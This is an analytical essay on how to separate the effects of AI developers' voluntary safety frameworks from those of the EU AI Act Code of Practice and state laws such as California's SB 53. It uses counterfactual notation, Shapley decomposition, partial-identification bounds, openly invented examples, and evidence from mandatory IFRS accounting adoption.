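# Separating the effects of voluntary AI safety frameworks from legal ones after the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

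## The companies' own safety frameworks and the laws that now require them

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and reduce severe risks from those models. Companies began writing these frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. Legal duties for these developers took effect in the European Union on 2 August 2025 and in California, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 1 January 2026. A company that now tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release may be following its own policy, a legal duty, or both, and an outsider cannot tell which from the test alone.

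Some developers keep their voluntary and legal commitments in separate documents. A company policy is a safety framework that a developer sets for itself beyond what the law requires, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A compliance framework is one that a developer publishes to satisfy a law. Anthropic and OpenAI now have both kinds.

### What a safety framework contains

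A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company picks categories of severe harm, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. For each category, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would consider the model dangerous without extra protection. It then specifies the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches that threshold.

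Suppose the category is biological weapons and the threshold is expert-level help with making one. Staff test the model on tasks that approximate that help. If the model falls short, the company releases it on ordinary terms. If it reaches the threshold, the company has promised to have protections in place before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security around the model's weights (its numerical parameters, which a thief could copy and run).

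A company makes nearly all the choices in its own safety framework. It sets the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework afterwards. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), recent assessments found that almost no developer had defined acceptable levels of risk. That left companies free to decide how much risk to impose on others when they were considering a release, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

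Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, dates the voluntary practice from that month in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, and four more joined later. Nordot reported at the time that the signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to publish a framework if they had not already done so. The pledge carried no penalty. METR and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, each later counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one when those counts appeared.

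In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature stated that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". It called this industry best practice but found that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and gave this as its reason for making reporting mandatory. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats the passage almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence.

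The finding is good evidence that the documents existed before the law and that companies published them, but it doesn't show whether the documents changed what anyone did inside a laboratory. A legislature also has some reason to stress that the leading companies already meet a new duty if it wants the duty to seem light.

### The EU: an optional code and binding duties

The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, places special duties for "systemic risk" on providers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train. According to METR's comparison of the European and American rules, the European AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. CSET lists the Act's four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious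 incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55, which contains them, gives little detail on what any of them involves.

The European Commission set out the detail in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns frontier developers. Signing is voluntary, but it brings what CSET describes as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta refused.

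Little beyond the decision to sign is therefore voluntary. A developer that signed in 2025 may have done so out of conviction, or because signing was the easiest way to meet a duty it could not escape. Because the signature is the same in either case, the number of signatories is weak evidence of how much developers would do without a law.

The chapter's demands are fairly specific. Before a major release decision a signatory has to examine four risks at a minimum:

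- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company that signs the EU Code of Practice estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, then compares the estimate with risk tiers. The company sets the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must do both before it sees the estimate. It should release the model only if every risk falls within the acceptable range. It also sends the AI Office a report before placing the model on the EU market and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators, for whom the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

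CSET judged these measures significantly more rigorous than the best practice of mid-2025. If that is right, the Code's effects should be easier to detect than those of a statute that mostly repeats what companies already do, because when a company starts doing something new shortly after a rule requires it, the rule is a likely explanation.

Outsiders will have trouble checking whether the Code changed companies' conduct, because much of that conduct is visible only to a regulator. Signatories share their frameworks and model reports with the AI Office, but they owe the public only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

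The duties became binding on developers on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California: the company writes the rule

SB 53 is a less ambitious successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the newer bill left out, including a mandatory ability to shut models down, safety duties before training starts, annual outside audits, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

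*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the states, where heavier bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. CSIS describes governments and companies as evolving together, and points out that Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating theirs, with the stated aim of informing them. This is a large part of why voluntary and legal motives are hard to separate. When a legislature models a law on what leading companies already do, those companies will look compliant on the first day whether or not the law affects them.

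SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must issue a basic report with each new model, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only large developers must have a safety framework, and the civil penalties clause names only them.

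SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers.

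SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it decides the content itself, and the law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

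If a company's safety framework says that an outside group will test every new model for hacking ability before release, the company could be penalized under SB 53 for releasing a model without that test. This is true even though SB 53 does not itself require outside testing. Skipping the test would not be a violation if the framework said only that the company "may consult outside experts where appropriate".

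The law turns a self-chosen promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Both effects can occur at once, which makes either one harder to measure. A test done under such a promise is voluntary at first, since the company could have left the promise out, but becomes compulsory once the company publishes the document.

A company can also change the framework it is held to. SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the new version to be as protective as the old one, so a company can lower a safeguard, explain why, and from then on be held only to the lower one.

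SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act, so a company can keep stricter commitments in a separate policy that this duty doesn't cover. But the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" in general, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. On a plain reading, that ban could also cover a misleading claim about how the company follows its voluntary policy.

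The one-million-dollar penalty is small, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it, and only the Attorney General can sue. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might well cost it more than the fine. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation of the Act, including a breach of the company's framework, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A company policy on its own gives them no comparable channel. This protected channel may be the law's main addition at companies whose written commitments did not change.

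### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and amendments then brought it close to California's law. The amendments replaced computing power with revenue as the test of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

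The amended text has the same thresholds and the same ten topics as SB 53. Its penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and, as under SB 53, they apply to a company that breaks its own framework. It remains stricter in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and the Attorney General will bring any lawsuits.

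Illinois went further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to do so. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. METR reads the audit as procedural because the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, penalties match New York's and again only the Attorney General may sue.

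An audit of this kind would be the first public, regular check by an outsider of a company's conduct against its written promises. Given the dates, it will come late for comparing behaviour before and after the laws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
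| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, as do the parts of Illinois SB 315 outside its framework and audit duties |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin |

### Enforcement and federal override as of December 2026

The AI Office has held its enforcement powers for four months, and California's Attorney General has been able to sue for almost a year. METR's comparison, updated on 28 July 2026, mentions no penalty under any of these laws, and neither does the summary of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November. Neither work was meant to list cases, so this is weak evidence that there have been none. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with one of its 2026 releases.

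The Carnegie report treats California as still at the start of implementation. The open choices it names include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Much of the relevant information is also confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. A developer could have changed its conduct considerably in 2026 in response to official questions without the public knowing.

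The federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws. CSIS recounts that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal statute that would override existing and future state rules on AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an override needs Congress or the courts. In November Carnegie was still describing SB 53 as a working law and the federal approach as unsettled. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

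State officials present their laws as a response to that lack of federal legislation. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling". The American Enterprise Institute is usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments.

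The US government has meanwhile added voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit (September 2026) lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta had declined to sign the EU Code.

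The accord is voluntary, but it overlaps with what Illinois will require from 2028. If one of these companies hires an outside auditor in 2027, the reason could plausibly be its own policy, the accord or preparation for the Illinois deadline.

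## What separating a voluntary effect from a legal one means

Separating the effect of a company's own policy from the effect of the law requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, for example if the same company had no policy, or if there were no law. Statisticians call these hypothetical situations counterfactuals, and a little notation helps keep them apart.

### Four levels of conduct

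Let Y(v,l) be some measure of a company's conduct, for instance the percentage of its model releases that come with a published risk assessment. The letter v is 1 if the company has its own policy and 0 if it doesn't. The letter l is 1 if the law applies and 0 if it doesn't. That gives four possible levels of conduct for each company, and three differences between them matter most:

- The earlier voluntary effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the difference the policy made before any law applied.
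- The remaining voluntary effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the difference the policy makes now that the law applies too.
- The legal effect on a company with a policy is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0).

The notation comes from experiments with two treatments. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (Pashley, Hunter and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a hypothetical trial of caesarean sections, in which surgeons can open the abdomen in two ways and close the uterus in two ways. Each patient has four possible outcomes, but doctors see only one. The effect of one step can depend on how the surgeon did the other, which is why this section defines two separate effects for the policy.

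Outsiders can see some of the four levels, but never all of them for one company at one time.

| Level | Who shows it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0,0): neither | Any company before it wrote a policy, or a small developer with no policy that no law covers | The models were weaker or are smaller |
| Y(1,0): policy only | Anthropic from September 2023 until the EU duties began | The company may already have been preparing for a law |
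| Y(0,1): law only | A covered developer that never wrote a policy of its own | It may care less about safety than companies that did |
| Y(1,1): both | Anthropic and OpenAI today | Much of the conduct is confidential |

Y(0,1) is the outcome when a company has legal requirements but no voluntary policy. It has never been observed for Anthropic, which would have to scrap its Responsible Scaling Policy and keep only its compliance framework. The effect that a voluntary policy still has once the law applies depends on this outcome, which no company with such a policy has ever shown. The legal effect is easier to estimate because the same company has operated both with and without the legal requirements, though at different dates and with different models.

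More releases wouldn't fix this. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which remain no matter how many observations we have. With a thousand more Anthropic releases, we could estimate Y(1,1) very precisely, but we would learn nothing about Y(0,1) without a further assumption.

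The condition v = 0 is also ambiguous. It could mean that the company never wrote the document, or that it never had the concern that led it to write one. If a safety team would have run the same tests without a published policy, the document has almost no effect, even though the team's voluntary effort has a large one. The question here is about the documents, so v = 0 means the same company and staff without the policy. Comparing Anthropic with a less cautious company would mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the concern behind it.

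The value v = 1 also covers very different policies, because a firm promise and a loosely worded one both count as having a policy. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) makes the standard assumption that treatments have no hidden versions. That assumption is plainly false for safety frameworks, so an average effect across companies would combine strong policies with nearly empty ones.

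Even the levels that outsiders can in principle observe are poorly measured. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is still little outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. The report also cites a study which found that earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly. An analyst who took Y(1,0) from the text of the policies would probably set it too high.

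### An invented example

Suppose the following percentages of a hypothetical developer's releases would have a published risk assessment. The numbers are invented.

| | No law | Law applies |
|---|---|---|
| No company policy | 40 | 75 |
| Company policy | 70 | 80 |

Together the policy and the law raise the share by 40 points, from 40 to 80. The split between them depends on which we count first. If we count the policy first, the share rises from 40 to 70, so the policy accounts for 30 points and the law for the other 10. If we count the law first, the share rises from 40 to 75, so the law accounts for 35 points and the policy for 5. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the policy caused most of the increase or hardly any of it.

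Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that have several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study of chronic cough in which smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2 percent. Counting smoking first leaves 10.0 percent for dust. Counting dust first would give it a larger share if some of the people with a cough had been exposed to both.

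One way out is to average over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. In the example the policy gets (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points and the law gets (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, say that it is the only division with four properties:

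- The shares add up to the whole.
- The order of counting makes no difference.
- A factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- The shares scale in proportion if the outcome does.

If the two effects added up, a company with both the policy and the law would reach 40 + 30 + 35 = 105 percent, which is impossible. The actual figure is 80 percent, 25 points lower. The Shapley value handles this overlap by subtracting half of the shortfall from each effect, so the policy's effect falls from 30 points to 17.5 and the law's from 35 to 22.5.

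Splitting the overlap equally is a convention, and it can hide how the law changes the policy's effect. A second company might have values of 40 with neither, 50 with only the policy, 55 with only the law and 80 with both. Its policy adds 10 points without the law and 25 with it, so the average is 17.5 again, and the law again gets 22.5. But the law makes this company's policy much more effective, whereas it made the first company's policy nearly redundant.

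The right number depends on the question. A legislator considering repeal needs the legal effect, which is 10 points at the first company and 30 at the second. A board thinking of dropping the policy needs the remaining voluntary effect, which is 5 points at the first and 25 at the second. Someone judging the voluntary period from 2023 to 2025 needs the earlier voluntary effect, which is 30 points at the first and 10 at the second. None of them needs the average of 17.5, which is useful for dividing credit when someone insists on a single division. For most purposes the separate differences are better.

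Separating the effects also gets harder with more causes. Adding the White House accord of September 2026 as a third factor would raise the number of levels from four to eight, and a covered company would still show only one at a time.

### Limits in place of a single number

The example is easy because all four values are known. In practice, an analyst might know only that the company reaches 80 with both its policy and the law in place. The remaining voluntary effect is then 80 minus the unknown value the company would reach under the law alone, and the useful question is how precisely that value can be estimated.

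Economists call this partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data and believable assumptions allow. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

| Assumption added | Range for the remaining voluntary effect |
|---|---|
| None | −20 to 80 points |
| The policy never lowers the share | 0 to 80 points |
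| A company doing only what the law requires would reach at least 60 | 0 to 20 points |

The first range is wide because the law-only share could be anything from 0 to 100. The second row assumes monotone treatment response, meaning that the treatment never lowers the outcome. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) shows that the lower limit on the effect is then zero. The third row narrows the range the most. If the law alone would bring the company to at least 60, the policy can't be responsible for more than 20 of the 80 points. The true figure of 5 lies inside this range, but the data can't distinguish it from the other values there.

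The floor of 60 rests on a reading of the statute and an expectation that companies will comply. SB 53 requires documents more than it dictates their content, so a floor on whether the documents exist is fairly safe, but a floor on the quality of the assessments would be mostly guesswork. Raising the floor to 75 would cut the upper limit to 5 points, but hardly anyone could defend 75. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

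Limits can also show how two effects compare when neither is known exactly. Suppose the company's share before the law was 70, and similar developers without policies never got above 50. If the company would have done no better than they did without its policy, its earlier voluntary effect was at least 20 points. Its remaining voluntary effect is at most 20, so the policy matters no more now than it did before the law.

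People who argue about this in public tend to leave out the ranges. A company that says it would have done all this anyway is claiming that Y(1,0) would equal Y(1,1) today, while a critic who says the company acts only because it must is claiming that Y(1,0) would have fallen back to Y(0,0). Nobody can observe today's Y(1,0) for a company that the law covers. Manski calls contradictory predictions like these, each resting on its own assumptions, "dueling certitudes".

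### Conduct with two sufficient motives

Conduct is overdetermined when either of two motives alone would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a company's policy promised to test a release for biological-weapons knowledge, and the company would have run the same test to satisfy the law if it had never written the policy. The test would still happen if only the policy or only the law were removed, but not if both were.

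Courts usually test causation by asking whether the result would have occurred but for the thing in question. By that test, neither the policy nor the law caused this release, because removing only one of them would not have prevented it. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list such overdetermination among the cases that trouble counterfactual accounts of causation. Their alternative is, roughly, to set aside the information that the event happened and ask whether the candidate cause would bring it about. On that approach, the policy and the law are both causes. The two answers fit the same facts, so the question of which motive caused the release can lack a single answer.

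In an invented example of 100 releases, 40 get an assessment with or without the policy or the law, and neither measure ever stops an assessment that would otherwise have happened. The policy alone would add 30 assessments and the law alone would add 35, but together they add only 40 rather than 65. At least 25 of those 40 releases would therefore be assessed under either the policy or the law alone, so removing just one would change nothing for them.

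Timing sometimes indicates whether a voluntary policy or a legal duty led a company to run a test. If staff ran the test in March because the policy called for it at the end of training, and the legal duty would have applied only at release in June, the policy is the natural explanation. But people within a company may have different reasons for supporting the same test. A researcher may run it because she is worried about weapons, while a lawyer approves the budget because he is worried about the Attorney General. Their testimony is still useful, mostly as evidence of what the company would have done if one of those reasons had gone away.

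A policy with a small remaining effect still has value as insurance against the law's repeal. If the law were repealed, the first invented company would fall to 70 with its policy and to 40 without it. With a one-in-five chance of repeal, the policy's expected contribution is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points, twice its effect while the law stands. This assumes that the company would keep and follow the policy after a repeal, which is far from certain.

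### Four ways a law can change the voluntary part

A company can rewrite its policy, or start treating it differently, because of the law, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the policy stays fixed. This can happen in four ways, and each would have different effects that outsiders could look for.

| How the law affects the policy | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| It replaces the policy | Commitments leave the company policy and survive at equal strength in the compliance framework, while promises that go beyond the law disappear |
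| It adds force to the policy | The text stays much the same and the company keeps its promises more often |
| It makes companies promise less | The text that binds the company becomes vaguer than its earlier policy, with "will" turning into "may" |
| Companies act on it in advance | Conduct changes before the law takes effect, mainly on topics the law covers |

In the simplest case, the legal framework replaces the voluntary one. A company with a compliance framework may see little reason to maintain a second document, and the remaining voluntary effect then shrinks towards zero. The best place to look for that effect is in promises the law doesn't require, such as stopping the training of a dangerous model. If a company drops such a promise, SB 53 has no requirement that replaces it.

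Replacement has happened at least once, though only partly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy into a compliance document. Anthropic's published account of the revision didn't connect the two. Wholesale replacement would have produced many such moves, but they look rare. Of the 187 changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and for which the developer had published some account of the revision, only eight were relocations, including moves into non-binding recommendations.

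The law may instead strengthen the effect of a company's policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two functions of these documents: letting a company experiment with unsettled practices, and giving outsiders specific commitments to hold it to. The published documents fit experimentation better, but SB 53's penalties push towards accountability. If the penalties work, the gap between what companies promise and what they do should narrow, as at the second invented company, where the policy's effect grew from 10 points to 25.

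*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. When the standard binds both the developer and the specialists at an appropriate level, it works as a commitment mechanism, and both safety and performance are higher than without regulation. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire.

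The model applies only loosely to the actual laws. SB 53 differs from the case that backfires in the model because it binds developers, and from the case that succeeds because it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. The model shows that a law can strengthen or undermine safety effort, but not which SB 53 does.

The same penalties give companies a reason to promise less. This effect is easy to confuse with replacement, because in both cases commitments disappear from the company policy. The two can be distinguished by reading the compliance framework. Under replacement, the commitment appears there at full strength. If companies are promising less, the compliance framework is the vaguest document, because SB 53 obliges them to follow it, and any ambitious language remains only in a separate company policy.

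Zhu reports that 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share was 78 percent for revisions released before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent for later ones. If the law had frightened companies into promising less, the share should have risen instead.

That is only weak evidence against the mechanism. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and Claude models did the first round of coding, with no human coder independent of the author. The corpus consists mainly of the companies' standing policies, but the pressure to promise less should be strongest in their compliance documents. Companies may also have softened their language in 2025, when they already expected the law.

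That last possibility is an example of anticipation, in which a company changes its conduct before a law takes effect because it expects the law. Anticipation makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, because part of the law's effect is counted as voluntary. Suppose the first invented company, expecting the law, raised its share from 70 to 77 in the last months before the start date. An analyst who treated those months as the period without a law would put the legal effect at 3 points instead of 10, and the earlier voluntary effect at 37 instead of 30.

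Companies had three months to prepare between SB 53's signature and its start, and more than a year between the AI Act's enactment and its duties for these models. They could also have prepared for rules that were never enacted. CSIS reports that in July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement from the final text. If a developer hired new outside evaluators that August and let the contracts lapse after September, that would be fairly clear evidence that it had anticipated the requirement, because neither its own policy nor the enacted law would explain the pattern.

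The same idea may also undermine the definition of the earlier voluntary effect. In 2023, when companies began writing frameworks, OpenAI publicly called for licensing the most capable models, and the European Union was already revising its AI Act to cover such models. Companies may have written some of those frameworks to shape or prevent regulation. If so, Y(1,0) includes some legal pressure, and part of what looks voluntary in 2024 was a response to laws that didn't yet exist. A practical convention is to set l = 0 whenever no legal duty is in force, and to count expected laws among a company's possible reasons for writing a policy.

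These mechanisms can operate together. A company could tighten its testing because the law now backs that promise, and weaken its language on pausing because it no longer wants to be held to it. The overall trend in its framework could hide these opposite changes, which is a reason to compare commitments one by one.

### When the laws copied the frameworks

The notation treats the policy and the law as separate inputs, but legislators drew on what companies were already doing, so part of the legal effect may be an indirect effect of the voluntary frameworks. This breaks the standard method's assumption that one company's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, since Anthropic's 2023 policy may have influenced a law that now binds xAI.

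One way voluntary frameworks influenced the law is easy to trace. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a study from outside experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to draw on industry expertise and recognize leading safety practices, but took no position on any bill. SB 53 followed three months later, and its findings cited the frameworks that companies had already published.

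Let v now stand for the frameworks of the whole industry, and take the first set of invented numbers, where the level with both the frameworks and the law is 80. If the law would not have passed without the frameworks, the level without them would be 40, so their total effect is 40 points, 5 directly and 35 through the law. If the law would have passed anyway in the same form, the level without them would be 75, so their effect is 5 points. If there is a one-in-five chance that the law depended on them, the expected level without them is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68, so their expected effect is 12 points, 7 of them through the law.

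The argument for counting the indirect part is that leaving it out would badly understate what the voluntary period achieved. Frameworks showed that companies could publish thresholds and safeguards without obvious commercial harm. CSIS found that modest bills passed while more demanding ones failed, which also suggests that existing practice made the laws easier to pass. Without companies' experience of writing frameworks, lawmakers would probably have had less to draw on when requiring companies to write and follow them.

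However, the frameworks and the laws may have had common causes. CSIS notes that many of the same people worked on several texts at once. For example, Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California study and a vice chair of the working group on transparency for the EU Code. The computing threshold in most of the state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, not from a company policy. If the same experts would have given legislators similar advice without any company documents, the frameworks deserve much less indirect credit for the laws.

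A more serious objection is that without the frameworks, legislators would have had less reason to think that companies could regulate themselves, and might have passed a stricter law than SB 53, closer to SB 1047. If that law would have brought the invented company to 85, the frameworks' indirect effect is 75 − 85 = −10 points, and their total effect, after adding the 5 direct points, is −5. The duty to use outside evaluators was dropped from both SB 53 and RAISE amid industry opposition, which gives the objection some support, but this shows the influence of lobbying more than of the frameworks. California's one attempt at a stricter law ended in a veto, so a stricter alternative was far from assured.

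Counting the indirect effect can also lead to double counting. If 7 of the law's points go to the frameworks, they can't also count toward the law when the two contributions are added. A company that publishes a framework in 2026 only because SB 53 requires it is responding to the law rather than acting voluntarily, even if the law copied that requirement from voluntary frameworks.

The influence of voluntary frameworks on legislation is probably best assessed separately. It bears on whether the frameworks were worth having, but not on whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's own policy changes what that company does today. A company's influence on SB 53 does not show that it follows its own policy.

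## Evidence from other fields where voluntary conduct became required

Outsiders can't observe what an AI developer with its own safety policy would do under the law alone. Research on company reporting provides partial evidence. Some firms adopted international accounting standards, or did social and environmental work, years before a rule applied to everyone, and economists have compared them with the firms that waited. An experiment in Israeli day-care centres is also useful because the researchers introduced a penalty for breaking an unwritten expectation and later removed it.

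A law can affect a company's own policy in four ways: it can replace the policy, add force to it, make companies promise less, or change conduct in advance. These cases provide more evidence about some of these effects than others.

### Firms that had already adopted the standard

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are accounting rules meant to make companies' accounts comparable across borders. Some listed companies switched to them by choice. Most of the countries that later made them compulsory did so for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2005.

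Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, studied 26 of these countries, where more than 3,100 firms in their sample had to switch. They compared these firms with firms from 25 countries that did not require the standards. They also divided voluntary adopters into "early" ones, which switched before their government announced the mandate, and "late" ones, which switched after the announcement but before the deadline.

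The main outcome was how easily investors could trade a firm's shares. If accounts become more informative, buyers have less reason to fear that sellers know something they don't, and trading gets cheaper. In the simplest comparison, the proportion of days with no change in share price fell from 31.2 percent in 2004 to 27.7 percent in 2005 for forced adopters, and from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for the comparison firms. The proportion therefore fell by 2.1 percentage points more for forced adopters, which is the estimated effect of the mandate if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

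Daske and colleagues then controlled for firm size, share turnover and other characteristics, and estimated the total cost of buying and selling a share. Before adoption, this was $423 per $10,000 traded for a typical firm.

| Type of firm | Change when it switched by choice | Change when the standards became compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Forced adopter | Does not apply | −$12 |
| Late voluntary adopter | −$47 | −$34 |
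| Early voluntary adopter | No significant change | −$61 |

Early adopters' trading costs fell about five times as much as forced adopters' did. This is surprising because early adopters already used the standards, so a law that merely duplicated their practice should not have changed their costs. The legal effect was larger for firms that already had the voluntary practice than for firms that didn't. The second invented company has the same pattern, with the law adding 30 points if it has a policy and 15 if it doesn't.

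At face value, this supports the idea that a law adds force to a voluntary commitment. Many early adopters had started with incomplete IFRS accounts, or published them alongside accounts under national rules, and could go back to the national rules whenever they liked. The mandate removed that option. SB 53 does something similar by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes.

Daske and colleagues discuss two other explanations. One is that early adopters gained because investors could now compare them with everyone else. If so, they should have gained less in industries where many competitors had already switched. The estimated gain was smaller in those industries, but the difference was statistically insignificant.

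The more serious possibility is that other reforms contributed to the gains. Many countries tightened enforcement, auditing and corporate governance along with the accounting rules, and those reforms would have helped voluntary and forced adopters alike. The gains in trading appeared only in countries with a relatively strong rule of law. Firms already overseen by the US securities regulator because they had listed shares on a US exchange gained little if anything. Daske and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gains "solely or even primarily" to the mandate. I think the evidence still supports some added force from the mandate, but that force may have come more from enforcement than from the legal text.

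They also found smaller effects where national rules already resembled IFRS, and the largest effects where those rules differed a lot from IFRS and the legal system was strong. That fits the earlier expectation that the EU Code's effects will be easier to detect than SB 53's.

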